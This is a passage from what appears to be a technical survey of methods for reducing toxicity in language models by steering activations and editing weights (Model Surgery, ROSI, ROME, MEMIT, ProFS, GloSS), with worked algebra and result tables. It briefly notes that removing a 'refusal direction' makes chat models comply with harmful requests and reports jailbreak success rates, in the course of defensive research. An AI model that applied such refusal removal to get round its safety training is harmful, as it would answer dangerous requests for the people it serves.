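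*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports the largest reductions in toxicity. Its method, A-LQR, treats the layers as approximately linear and uses control theory to calculate how much to adjust the activations at each one. With prompts from Jigsaw, toxicity fell from 8.42% to 0.06% on Llama-3.2-1B and from 5.92% to 0.58% on Qwen2.5-3B. Perplexity rose by 18% and 13%, but the share of distinct word pairs in the output stayed about the same, so the models had not become repetitive. These figures can't be ranked against AurA's because the prompts and models differ.

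Suau and colleagues speculated that intervening only when needed would preserve more of the model's abilities than intervening on every prompt, and *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) supports this. Its method, DSAS, adjusts the strength of an existing intervention to the input. Adding DSAS to three shifting methods, including LinEAS, improved the trade-off between toxicity and general performance on two Qwen 2.5 models and Gemma 2. However, a strength that varies with the input can't be folded into a fixed weight matrix, so the model needs extra code every time it runs.

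## Editing weights with rank-one changes

Changing the weights once avoids the extra code that an input-dependent intervention needs on every run. The simplest weight edits have rank one, such as damping a single neuron or removing a single direction from a layer's output.

### Two edits with the same form

Let $w_m^{\top}$ be row $m$ of a weight matrix $W$, and let $e_m$ be the column vector with a 1 in position $m$ and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying that row by a damping factor $a$ gives

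$$W' = W - (1-a)\,e_m w_m^{\top}.$$

The subtracted term is a column times a row, so the edit has rank one. Setting $a = 0$ silences the unit. When AurA is stored in the weights, it is a sum of such edits, one for each damped neuron. Each neuron's value vector is a column of the second MLP matrix, so damping the neuron's activation amounts to rescaling that column, which is also a rank-one change.

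To remove a direction, start from the layer's output. For an input $x$ the layer writes $Wx$. If $v$ is a toxic direction of length 1, the number $v^{\top}Wx$ measures how much of that output lies along $v$, and subtracting this amount of $v$ leaves $Wx - v(v^{\top}Wx)$. Since this works for every $x$, one can make the change in the matrix itself:

$$W' = W - v\,(v^{\top}W).$$

Here the column is $v$ and the row is $v^{\top}W$. Take a tiny layer with two inputs and two outputs:

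$$W = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \quad v = \begin{pmatrix}0.6\\ 0.8\end{pmatrix}, \quad v^{\top}W = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0.8\end{pmatrix},$$

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}1.2 & 0.48\\ 1.6 & 0.64\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.8 & -0.48\\ -0.6 & 0.36\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input $(1, 1)$, the original layer outputs $(2, 2)$, whose component along $v$ is 2.8. The edited layer outputs $(0.32, -0.24)$, whose component along $v$ is $0.192 - 0.192 = 0$. Both outputs have a component of 0.4 along $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is perpendicular to $v$, so the edit did not change the rest of the output.

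A partial edit multiplies the second term by a strength $\lambda$ below 1, which leaves a share $1 - \lambda$ of the output along $v$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the same input gives $(1.16, 0.88)$, of which 1.4 lies along $v$, half the original amount. A strength above 1 pushes the output past zero to the opposite side. (GPT-2's layers also add a fixed bias $b$, which can have a component along $v$ of its own. Full removal has to subtract $v(v^{\top}b)$ from it as well.)

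### What each edit reaches

Silencing the first row of the example matrix, instead of removing $v$, gives the output $(0, 2)$ for the input $(1, 1)$, which still has a component of 1.6 along $v$. A row edit silences one unit, including any harmless information it carried, while the other units still contribute along $v$.

A direction edit changes every neuron that writes along $v$. The columns of the example, $(2, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$, are the value vectors of two neurons, with components of 2 and 0.8 along $v$, and the edit removes both components. This helps if toxicity is spread thinly over thousands of neurons, as the weak AUROCs of single neurons suggest. But the edit also removes this component from neurons whose contribution along $v$ is harmless.

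One can also combine the two methods by removing $v$ from the value vectors of only a few chosen neurons. The change is still a multiple of $v$ for every input, so it still has rank one. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of edit is preferable to silencing because a neuron's activation controls only whether it engages, while its value vector encodes several features, all of which are lost when the activation is set to zero. Their method targets memorised training text and uses constrained optimisation to change the value vectors as little as possible.

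A fixed edit acts on every input. Removing $v$ changes the output in proportion to how strongly the layer would have written along $v$, so the edit is somewhat selective. But it can't distinguish an insult from a moderator's report that quotes the insult if both produce the same output along $v$. The edit also changes only one matrix. Other MLP layers, the attention blocks and the token embeddings can still write along $v$, which is one reason most methods edit many layers.

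The strength of a rank-one edit needs tuning, much like a learning rate. Multiplying an edit by 1,000 leaves its rank at one, so a rank-one edit can be large enough to ruin a model, as happened with a Llama 3.2 model. A closed-form formula may not give the best strength either. *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2026) tested edits that insert facts and found that in most settings the best strength was slightly above the formula's.

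Several rank-one edits to the same matrix add up to a change whose rank can be as high as the number of edits. ProFS, GloSS and EigenShift all make changes of rank greater than one.

### Rank-one edits against toxic text

Beniwal and Singh use rank-one edits to reduce toxicity, as an alternative to scaling activations. They measure how activations differ between toxic and neutral prompts, and both kinds of rank-one edit rely on these differences. One kind damps the neurons that the differences identify, and the other averages the differences into a vector and removes that direction.

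Across five models, two benchmarks and 90 configurations, they report that toxicity fell consistently while language quality was maintained. But the reductions for the Gemma and Qwen models discussed earlier were modest, and the same results include the ruined Llama 3.2 model, so language quality can't have been maintained in every configuration. With 90 configurations, some will look good by luck, so anyone who picks the best one should check it on new prompts.

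Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Model Surgery*, edit a different matrix and report much larger reductions. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a linear probe to distinguish toxic from non-toxic comments, using the model's average hidden state for each comment. The part of the probe that points towards toxic text is a vector $p$.
2. Among the 352,256 rows of the gate matrices in Llama 2 7B, find the 16,384 that point most nearly opposite to $p$, an average of 512 per layer.
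3. Add $\alpha p$ to each of these rows, with $\alpha = 1.08$.

The paper doesn't describe this as a rank-one edit, but it is one. If $G$ is a layer's gate matrix and $s$ is a column vector with a 1 for each selected row and a 0 for every other, the third step is

$$G' = G + \alpha\, s\, p^{\top},$$

which adds one column times one row. The edit changes 67 million weights, yet the 4,096 entries of the probe, a list of rows and one strength are enough to specify it. Because it relies on a trained probe, it counts as retraining-free in the middle grade.

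*Model Surgery* activates selected neurons rather than removing a toxic direction. These neurons are usually inactive on toxic text because their rows point away from it. For example, if a neuron has a gate value of −3 on an abusive sentence and $p \cdot x = 4$, the edit raises the gate value to $-3 + 1.08 \times 4 = 1.32$. The SiLU output then rises from −0.14 to about 1.04, so the neuron becomes active. On a maths question, $p \cdot x$ is close to zero, so the neuron's activation hardly changes.

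The weight change has rank one, but the resulting changes in the layer's output don't all lie along one line. Each newly active neuron adds its own value vector, multiplied by its "up" factor, which can be positive or negative. The selection step uses neither the value vectors nor the up factors, so the algebra doesn't guarantee that their combined effect moves the output away from toxicity. Measurements suggest that it does, since the original probe's error on toxic comments rose from 0.259 to 0.365 after the edit. By the probe's measure, the hidden states for those comments became less toxic. The paper acknowledges that it has not fully explored why the method works.

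The tests on Llama 2 7B used the challenge subset of RTP and ToxiGen, a benchmark of machine-written statements about minority groups, many of them hateful without containing any swearword. "Ability" below is the average score on four tests of mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and question answering:

| Intervention | RTP toxicity | ToxiGen toxicity | Ability | Wikipedia perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
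| None | 51.4 | 79.1 | 35.9 | 6.10 |
| DPO | 8.5 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 6.67 |
| Probe subtracted from the final hidden state | 15.9 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.76 |
| *Model Surgery* | 5.2 | 39.9 | 34.9 | 6.53 |
| Same rows, random direction | 41.2 | 76.9 | 35.1 | 6.29 |
| Same direction, random rows | 15.0 | 74.5 | 34.7 | 6.43 |

The edit removed more toxicity than DPO on both benchmarks but reduced the model's ability slightly more. It took half an hour on one graphics processor, compared with 6.9 hours for DPO. It also did far less damage than subtracting the probe while the model runs.

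The last two rows of the table are random controls, which most papers omit. A random direction removed only 20% of the RTP toxicity, so the choice of direction matters. Random weight rows with the right direction still removed 71%, so on RTP the selection of neurons contributes much less than the probe does. On ToxiGen, both the right direction and the selected neurons were necessary.

RTP results were similar on other models. Mistral-7B's toxicity fell from 46.9 to 7.7, while its perplexity rose only from 5.83 to 6.02. On Llama 2 70B, RTP toxicity fell from 43.5 to 11.8, but ToxiGen toxicity fell only from 84.2 to 67.7.

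The sample outputs are less reassuring than the scores. After the edit, one hostile completion about trans people became the empty statement that they are "a part of the very thing they are a part of". The completion for another prompt, about a feminist who berates a man, now calls the man a "suffering male artist". Both completions are non-toxic but don't make much sense, and the perplexity of 6.53 does not reflect this.

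*Model Surgery* also includes a small test of stacking edits. A second edit, with a new probe, made the detoxified model more negative in tone. RTP toxicity stayed low, at 5.4, but ability fell further, from 34.9 to 33.2, and perplexity rose from 6.53 to 7.14. Small losses from individual edits can therefore accumulate.

### Strengthening refusal is a different aim

Other rank-one edits target whether a chat model refuses harmful requests. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, introduce Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI). Earlier work had used the projection edit above to remove a "refusal direction" from chat models, which made them comply with harmful requests. ROSI strengthens that direction instead. It subtracts the model's average activation on 50 harmless instructions from its average on 50 harmful ones, scales the result to a unit vector $r$, and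 adds a multiple of $r$ to every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r\, \bar{w}^{\top},$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average of the rows of $W$.

This row vector is an odd choice because the product $\bar{w}^{\top}x$ equals the average of the entries of $Wx$, which has no obvious connection with harm or refusal. If that average is negative for an input, the edit pushes the output away from refusal. The paper's justification is that the edit pushes the output toward refusal for an average input.

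The edit raised the share of 550 harmful instructions that the model refused from 81.3% to 99.5% for Yi-6B-Chat and from 90.4% to 99.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. On WildJailbreak, a set of prompts written to get around a model's safety training, it reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 90.7% to 36.7%. General test scores barely changed, but the edited models complied with fewer harmless requests, especially the smallest ones. The Qwen2.5-0.5B model's compliance with these requests fell from 98.6% to 91.4%.

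ROSI's tests cover only refusal, so these results don't show that it reduces toxic wording. The method also needs a refusal signal to amplify. Abu Shairah and colleagues tried it on Dolphin models, whose developers had tuned them to comply with everything. Refusals by a 3B model rose from 50.0% to 86.0% when the researchers included a safety instruction while extracting the direction, but fell to 33.6% when they left it out. A base model with no safety training might well have the same problem.

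In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) give a better-motivated choice of row vector. They prove that a rank-one edit changes a component's output only along $v$ if its column is a multiple of $v$, and not otherwise. They then show that $v^{\top}W$ is the row that makes the edit strongest on the inputs where the component's output along $v$ is already largest. The projection edit uses the same row, so this result gives the simplest formula a second justification.

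What *Steer2Edit* adds is a separate strength for every attention head and MLP neuron. It scores each component by the cosine similarity $g$ between its average output and a direction that stands for the desired behaviour. The edit strength is then

$$\lambda = \mathrm{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g| - \rho\alpha,\ 0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)},$$

where $\rho$ sets the overall budget and $\alpha$ the preference for leaving components untouched. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.4$, a component with $g = 0.5$ gets a strength of 1, one with $g = -0.35$ gets −0.5, and one with $g = 0.1$ gets no edit at all. The formula reinforces components that support the behaviour and weakens those that oppose it. Compared with adding the same direction to the activations at run time, the edits improved safety by up to 17.2% at equal performance on other tasks. Safety here means resistance to jailbreaks, so someone would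 still have to test the method on toxic text.

### Editing a stored memory: ROME and MEMIT

All the edits so far act on a general direction. ROME, the fact-editing method of Meng and colleagues, aims at one particular input. It treats the second MLP matrix as a memory that maps keys to values. (A "value" in this sense is the layer's whole output for a token, not the value vector of one neuron.) Given a new key $k$ and a desired output $t$, it looks for the matrix that maps $k$ exactly to $t$ while changing the outputs for all other keys as little as possible, in the least-squares sense. The solution is

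$$W' = W + \frac{(t - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}.$$

The column is the gap between the desired and the current output. Multiplying both sides by $k$ cancels the fraction and leaves $W'k = t$, as required. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia, shows which input directions are most common in ordinary text.

Through $C$, the formula puts more of the change on input entries that ordinary text uses less. In the example matrix, suppose $k = (1, 1)$, which currently gives $(2, 2)$, and the desired output is $(0, 2)$. If ordinary text uses both input entries equally, the edit subtracts 1 from each entry of the top row. If ordinary text uses the first entry far more, so that $C$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, the edit subtracts 0.2 and 1.8 instead. Both edits turn the output for $(1, 1)$ into $(0, 2)$. The common input $(1, 0)$, whose first output was 2, has a first output of 1 after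 the first edit and 1.8 after the second.

The formula takes $t$ as an input, which ROME finds by gradient descent, testing each candidate after various short random prefixes. A second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions for "[subject] is a" close to the originals, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower after an edit places it in Paris.

MEMIT, the method of *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), extends this to thousands of facts. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME requires the new output to be exact, while MEMIT only minimises the squared error, which allows a closed-form solution for a whole batch:

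$$\Delta = R\,K^{\top}\,(C + KK^{\top})^{-1}.$$

$K$ has one column for each new key, and $R$ has one column for each gap between desired and current output. The rank of $\Delta$ can be as high as the number of edits. The relaxed requirement also makes each edit fall somewhat short. In the example with equal use of both inputs, MEMIT would move the output two-thirds of the way, from $(2, 2)$ to $(0.67, 2)$. MEMIT partly compensates by spreading the change over several layers.

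This is slower than subtracting averages. According to *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024), MEMIT takes up to 25 gradient steps for each target vector, estimates $C$ from 100,000 text samples, and needs about nine hours to insert 10,000 facts into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

Repeated editing also degrades the model. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) edited GPT-J sequentially with ROME and MEMIT and found that both increasingly altered neighbouring facts. ROME's edits kept succeeding until a single edit disabled the model. MEMIT's edits succeeded less often, but the model was more resistant to disabling edits and forgot just over a third as many earlier edits as it did with ROME.

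### Toxic continuations as memories

MEMIT edits facts about a subject, such as the Space Needle. Toxicity has no such subject, so using MEMIT against it requires a substitute. In *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025) split each prompt into phrases and use the phrase that Perspective rates most toxic as the key. They replace the value, which is the first token of the toxic continuation, with either the first token of a harmless reply or a canned refusal to engage with provocative prompts.

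They took 1,298 RTP prompts that look innocuous (toxicity below 0.5) but whose continuations by GPT-2 XL average above 0.5. To find the layers responsible, they used causal tracing, which adds noise to the chosen phrase to make the toxic continuation less likely. It then restores the original activations at one place at a time to see where the toxic token's probability recovers most. For most prompts, the recovery was largest in the first six of the model's 48 layers.

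If toxic memories are stored there, editing those layers should work best. It did not. These are the results with the canned refusal as the target:

| Layers edited | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.86% | 78.19 |
| One random layer | 47.53% | 88.13 |
| Several random layers | 28.61% | 106.06 |
| Several random layers among the first 15 | 37.37% | 133 |
| One traced layer | 56.24% | 88.63 |
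| Several traced layers | 53.42% | 105.63 |

Editing several random layers lowered toxicity by 34 percentage points, while editing several traced layers lowered it by only 9, at almost the same perplexity. When the target was a harmless reply, editing random layers again gave lower toxicity (45.78%, against 57.40% for traced layers), but at a much higher perplexity (129 against 98.88).

However, the random edits look better than they are, because incoherent text counts as non-toxic. After one such edit, the model continued a prompt about internet outrage by describing a woman who "was trying to provoke provocative prompts with provocative prompts", evidently using words from the canned refusal. When Das and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the coherence of a sample of outputs, editing several random layers scored 2.73 and editing the traced layers scored 3.29. Perplexity was nearly the same for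 both, at 106.06 and 105.63 respectively.

They also tried deletion, which needs no replacement text. It reverses the objective and searches for an output vector that makes the toxic token less likely, while a penalty keeps the model's other predictions close to the original. The comparison covers about 100 prompts with ten continuations each:

| Method and layers | Toxic continuations | Perplexity | Coherence |
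|---|---|---|---|
| Edit, random early layers | 27.25% | 133 | 3.19 |
| Edit, traced layers | 31.27% | 105.63 | 3.29 |
| Deletion, random early layers | 19.41% | 125.94 | 3.69 |
| Deletion, traced layers | 22.25% | 102.38 | 3.82 |

Deletion from the traced layers has the lowest perplexity and the best coherence, and only deletion from random early layers leaves less toxicity. The 22.25% toxicity for the traced layers is not comparable with the 53.42% in the previous table, because these prompts are easier. The traced edit alone scores 31.27% on them, so deletion lowers toxicity by an estimated 9 percentage points more. The paper gives no figure for the unedited model on the same 100 prompts, so the total reduction is unknown.

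Das and colleagues conclude that tracing is useful for deletion, and a further comparison partly supports this. When they varied the weight of the penalty, deletion gave a better balance of toxicity and perplexity than editing did in the traced layers, but a worse one in random early layers. However, the evidence comes from one 2019 model and a small sample. A more basic limitation is that they measured toxicity on the same prompts whose memories they had edited. The results therefore show that MEMIT can suppress particular toxic continuations, but not whether the model becomes less toxic on other prompts.

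### Tracing a behaviour and choosing where to edit it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had already reported a mismatch between traced and effective layers in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and then used ROME to overwrite each one at several different layers. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. It should have been positive if tracing finds where a fact is stored. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

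The first of those percentages needs care because ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, so much of the variation must come from that layer. There is also little variation for tracing to predict where nearly every edit succeeds. But the finding held for other editing methods and other measures of success, including whether an edit carried over to paraphrases. It also held when the aim was to erase a fact, which is closer to detoxification. Across all these variants, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

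The explanation Hase and colleagues suggest is that information builds up in the residual stream from layer to layer, so an edit at one layer can override what several others have written, whether or not the fact was stored there. Tracing identifies where the information passes through, but an edit only has to change what reaches the output, which may be possible at many layers. They caution that they studied only short factual prompts in English and models of at most 6 billion parameters.

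Experiments on toxicity also suggest that the layers identified by tracing are not always the best ones to edit. Causal tracing and activation differences both point to early layers. In *Model Surgery*, however, leaving the first quarter of Llama 2's layers unedited raised RTP toxicity only from 5.2 to 6.2, while leaving the second quarter unedited raised it to 23.1. ProFS, applied to the first ten layers of GPT-2 Medium, made the model more toxic. Tracing may still be useful for understanding a model, and it may even help in choosing which layers to edit when the goal is deletion. But someone who wants to edit a model should try the same edit at several depths, including some that tracing does not favour, and compare the results on prompts that were not used to build the edit.

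## Removing several toxic directions from the weights

Most edits that use a single direction miss some toxic language, because toxic language doesn't all lie along one direction. In layer 14 of GPT-2 Medium, Uppaal and colleagues extracted the main directions that separate toxic from non-toxic sentences. The top tokens for the first were slurs and obscenities, and those for the second were milder words such as "damn", "stupid", "really" and "kinda". In layer 16, a third direction promoted terms for sex and sexual violence. Directions extracted from the same layer are perpendicular to one another, so removing the first doesn't change the others.

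Toxic directions also vary between layers. Duan and colleagues compared the top toxic directions of each pair of layers in Qwen3-0.6B-Base. The directions in layers 20 and 21 were almost the same, with a cosine similarity close to 1, but those in many other pairs were not very similar.

Removing directions one after another fails if they are not perpendicular. Take an output of $(1, 1, 1)$ and two toxic directions, $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Removing the first gives $(0, 1, 1)$. Removing the second from that gives $(-0.48, 0.36, 1)$, which has a component along the first direction again. The remedy is to find perpendicular vectors $v_1, \dots, v_k$ of length 1 that span the same space, and to remove them together:

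$$W' = (I - P)\,W, \qquad P = \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i v_i^{\top}.$$

In the example, this sets the first two entries to zero and leaves $(0, 0, 1)$. The change to $W$ has rank at most $k$. ProFS and GloSS both use this formula but find the vectors differently. EigenShift changes a different matrix and uses a different formula.

### ProFS: separate directions for each layer

ProFS needs matched pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences. For each layer it edits, it goes through these steps:

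1. Run the model over $N$ pairs and record one vector per sentence. Stack the toxic vectors as the rows of a matrix $X^{+}$ and the non-toxic ones as the rows of $X^{-}$, and subtract: $T_0 = X^{+} - X^{-}$.
2. Average the rows of $X^{-}$ to get a mean vector $\mu$, and remove its direction from every difference: $T = T_0\,(I - \mu\mu^{\top}/\lVert\mu\rVert^2)$.
3. Apply singular value decomposition to $T$. This gives perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the rows' total squared length lies along each. Keep the top $k$.
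4. Build $P$ from these directions and replace the second MLP matrix $W$ with $(I - P)W$.

For GPT-2 Medium, the main result uses 500 pairs, two directions per layer and layers 15 to 24. (The main text of the paper gives 11 as the first layer, but the reported toxicity matches the appendix's result for layers 15 to 24.)

The method fails without step 2, called centring. Suppose a sentence vector has one entry for common function words, one for insults and one for topic. Two non-toxic sentences have the vectors $(12, 0, 1)$ and $(10, 0, -1)$, and their toxic partners have $(9, 2, 1)$ and $(14, 2, -1)$. The differences are $(-3, 2, 0)$ and $(4, 2, 0)$. Function words vary more than insults here, so the top direction is about $(0.99, 0.12, 0)$, and removing it from the weights would mostly damage grammar. Centring removes the direction of the mean non-toxic vector, $(11, 0, 0)$, from the differences.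 Both differences become $(0, 2, 0)$, and the top direction becomes $(0, 1, 0)$, which represents only insults.

In GPT-2 the top tokens of $\mu$ are commas and words like "and" and "the". Centring makes every $v_i$ perpendicular to $\mu$, so the edit doesn't change the layer's output along $\mu$. When Uppaal and colleagues skipped centring, toxicity fell to 9.91%, compared with 26.83% for the full method, but perplexity rose to 94.89 and the text became incoherent. The edited model continued "The quick brown fox" with "urchin" and invented Latin, and it continued another prompt by repeating "c0".

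### Results, and how much data ProFS needs

Uppaal and colleagues compared ProFS with DPO on five models, giving ProFS 500 pairs and DPO 2,000. Toxicity is the average Detoxify score on the RTP challenge subset:

| Model | Toxicity, unmodified | DPO | ProFS | Perplexity, unmodified | DPO | ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 48.00% | 36.36% | 26.83% | 29.70 | 29.86 | 32.50 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.45% | 36.42% | 30.40% | 7.49 | 7.52 | 7.99 |
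| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 33.45% | 23.96% | 26.03% | 8.22 | 8.38 | 8.83 |
| OPT-6.7B | 46.47% | 45.31% | 43.49% | 14.67 | 14.37 | 13.83 |
| GPT-J-6B | 45.31% | 43.67% | 37.36% | 13.24 | 13.96 | 14.53 |

ProFS removed more toxicity than DPO on four of the five models. The reduction was by far the largest (44%) on GPT-2 Medium, the smallest model, and very small (6%) on OPT-6.7B. Perplexity rose by 7% to 10% on every model except OPT, so part of the advantage over DPO comes from a stronger intervention. That doesn't fully explain the advantage on GPT-2 Medium, where a milder ProFS edit to layers 10–20 still beat DPO, with a toxicity of 32.04% and a perplexity of 30.37. On the four larger models, the average score on seven zero-shot tasks changed by less than one point.

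Computing the edit for GPT-2 Medium took 16 seconds, compared with 187 seconds for DPO training on the same 500 pairs. ProFS also works better with little data. With 50 pairs, it reduced toxicity to 30.64%, while DPO left it at 47.38%. With only five pairs, ProFS still reduced toxicity to 40.68%. However, the standard deviation between runs was about 4 points with five pairs and almost 7 points with ten, so a single edit built from so few pairs is unreliable.

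More than 500 pairs brought almost no further gain (26.62% with 1,000), and the theory behind ProFS suggests why. In the simplest case, with one toxic direction and purely random noise, the paper's limit on the error in the estimated direction is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}},$$

where $D$ is the length of the vectors, 1,024 in GPT-2 Medium. The sum is 0.17 for 50 pairs, 0.08 for 500 and 0.06 for 1,000. Beyond that the second term dominates, and extra pairs can't reduce it.

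### Why swapped labels hardly matter

People often disagree about which text is toxic, so a calibration set will contain some wrong labels. If someone swaps the two labels in pair $i$, row $t_i$ of $T$ becomes $-t_i$. The directions that ProFS extracts are the eigenvectors of

$$T^{\top}T = \sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i t_i^{\top},$$

and $(-t_i)(-t_i)^{\top} = t_i t_i^{\top}$, so the sum stays the same. In the example above, the centred differences were $(0, 2, 0)$ twice. Swapping one pair gives $(0, 2, 0)$ and $(0, -2, 0)$, whose average is zero, but the direction with the largest squared length is still $(0, 1, 0)$. A method that subtracts averages would find nothing.

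Experimental results are consistent with the proof. When Uppaal and colleagues swapped half the labels in 500 pairs, toxicity after ProFS was 28.15%, compared with 26.83% with the original labels. Toxicity after DPO rose from 37.61% to 51.40%, which is worse than the unmodified model. The proof assumes $\mu$ is fixed, but in practice $\mu$ is the mean of the sentences labeled "non-toxic", so swapping labels changes it. This matters little in GPT-2 Medium because the toxic and non-toxic means point in almost the same direction.

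The result covers only swapped labels, which ProFS tolerates because it never uses the information about which sentence in a pair is toxic. It removes whatever differs most within the pairs, so if that is something other than toxicity, ProFS will remove it instead. The calibration pairs here share an opening but then differ in subject matter as well as toxicity. In one pair, a television advertisement features Donald Trump Jr. in the non-toxic version and the rapper Snoop Dogg in the toxic one. Such mismatches may be why the third and fourth directions in layer 14 promote words about disclaimers and nations.

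### ProFS against other kinds of method

DExperts, the decoding-time method with two extra language models, removes more toxicity than ProFS. In the same paper's comparison on GPT-2 Medium, it reduced toxicity to 13.87%, but the perplexity of its output, measured by GPT-2 XL, rose from 18.51 to 26.43, compared with 19.03 for ProFS. Someone who wants the lowest toxicity and has enough computing power might still choose DExperts. Toxification Reversal, which edits attention activations and needs two passes through the model, had results very close to those of ProFS, with a toxicity of 27.94% and a perplexity of 18.73.

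The paper also presents ProFS as the only one of these methods that withstands label noise, but DExperts was tested with more noise than ProFS and DPO. The test swapped half the labels for ProFS and DPO. For DExperts, it exchanged the toxic and non-toxic models, which amounts to swapping every label, and toxicity rose to 88%.

Uppaal and colleagues also tried ProFS on general preferences, using 500 pairs of better and worse chatbot answers. GPT-4o mini preferred the edited Mistral-7B to the original in 78.2% of cases, compared with 74.1% for the model trained with DPO. One of the paper's examples makes this measure look doubtful. Asked how to build a phishing site to steal colleagues' passwords, the original model gave a muddled explanation of encryption. GPT-4o mini preferred the edited model's answer, which was that the user can't, but could try, would probably succeed and would probably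 get caught.

### Is ProFS a cleaner version of a DPO step?

ProFS and DPO look unrelated, but Uppaal and colleagues argue that ProFS does roughly what a first step of DPO would do without the noise. Their argument uses a much simplified model, in which the probability of token $y$ is proportional to $\exp(e_y^{\top} W x)$. Here $x$ is the internal vector, $W$ a single weight matrix and $e_y$ the token's output embedding. With $+$ for toxic and $-$ for non-toxic text, the first DPO step changes $W$ in proportion to

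$$\sum_{i}\left(e_i^{-}(x_i^{-})^{\top} - e_i^{+}(x_i^{+})^{\top}\right).$$

(The paper's appendix labels the toxic text as the preferred one, which reverses the signs.) They then assume that each sentence vector is a sum of separate parts:

$$x_i^{+} = a_i^{+}\mu + B f_i + c_i + \text{noise}, \qquad x_i^{-} = a_i^{-}\mu + c_i + \text{noise}.$$

The columns of $B$ are the toxic directions, $f_i$ measures how much of each is present, and $c_i$ is the context that the two sentences share. Substituting these into the DPO step gives a term containing the toxic directions, along with terms for the mean, the context and the noise. DPO needs many examples to average out these unwanted terms. ProFS cancels the context by subtraction, removes the mean by centring and filters out most of the noise by keeping only the top directions.

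The argument has several gaps. Real models have non-linear layers, and DPO takes many steps. The derivation also drops the terms that make probabilities sum to 1 because it assumes they cancel, but they cancel only if $x_i^{+}$ and $x_i^{-}$ are equal, in which case there would be no toxic component to find. Finally, the toxic directions are on the right of each product in the formula, so they relate to the input of $W$, while ProFS multiplies $W$ on the left, which changes its output.

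An experiment on GPT-2 Medium gives better support because it examines what the matrix writes. Uppaal and colleagues computed the first DPO gradient $G$ for each layer's second MLP matrix and measured $\lVert PG\rVert/\lVert G\rVert$, the share of its length that falls within the ProFS directions. For a random matrix and two directions out of 1,024, this share would be about 0.04. The measured shares were far higher in the later layers and grew with the number of examples. But they stayed below 0.5, so less than a quarter of the gradient's squared length lies in the toxic subspace. The two methods therefore overlap, but most of DPO's first step lies outside the subspace that ProFS removes.

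### GloSS: one set of directions for all layers

Duan and colleagues object that ProFS edits every selected layer with that layer's own top directions, even where those directions have nothing to do with toxicity. GloSS instead collects candidates from all layers, discards the harmless ones and removes the same subspace everywhere:

1. For each layer, compute the centred differences and their top $k$ directions, as ProFS does, but from the MLP layer's output.
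2. Convert each candidate into its top tokens with the output embedding matrix. Its score is the share of those tokens that appear on a list of bad words.
3. Keep the candidates that score above $m + \alpha s$, where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores.
4. Apply principal component analysis, which again finds perpendicular main directions, and keep enough of them to explain a chosen share $\eta$ of the variation.
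5. Build one matrix $P$ from them and replace $W$ with $(I-P)W$ in every layer from a chosen starting layer onwards.

For example, if the average score is 0.08, the standard deviation is 0.12 and $\alpha = 2$, the threshold is 0.32, so a candidate needs at least four bad words among its top ten tokens to pass. The final subspace has 8 directions out of 4,096 for Qwen3-8B, and between 5 and 14 for the six models in the main tests.

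To support the idea of a shared subspace, Duan and colleagues multiplied a toxic direction from a middle layer by 100 and added it to the average activation of the first and last layers. The top tokens became swearwords. This is weak evidence, because adding a very large multiple of a vector whose top tokens are swearwords will give almost any vector similar top tokens. The high similarity between some layers' directions is stronger evidence.

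These are the main results, with the ablations (versions of the method that lack one part) in the last two rows for each model. The second toxicity column uses about 1,500 English prompts from PolygloToxicityPrompts:

| Model and method | RTP toxicity | Polyglot toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified | 0.452 | 0.614 | 10.60 |
| Self-Examination | 0.243 | 0.142 | 10.62 |
| DPO | 0.392 | 0.376 | 11.28 |
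| ProFS | 0.317 | 0.388 | 12.47 |
| GloSS | 0.253 | 0.134 | 11.38 |
| GloSS without ranking | 0.298 | 0.314 | 15.24 |
| Random subspace | 0.462 | 0.589 | 13.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unmodified | 0.427 | 0.643 | 9.71 |
| Self-Examination | 0.248 | 0.175 | 9.71 |
| DPO | 0.275 | 0.293 | 10.71 |
| ProFS | 0.296 | 0.183 | 11.59 |
| GloSS | 0.245 | 0.161 | 11.16 |
| GloSS without ranking | 0.305 | 0.241 | 12.47 |
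| Random subspace | 0.413 | 0.641 | 12.57 |

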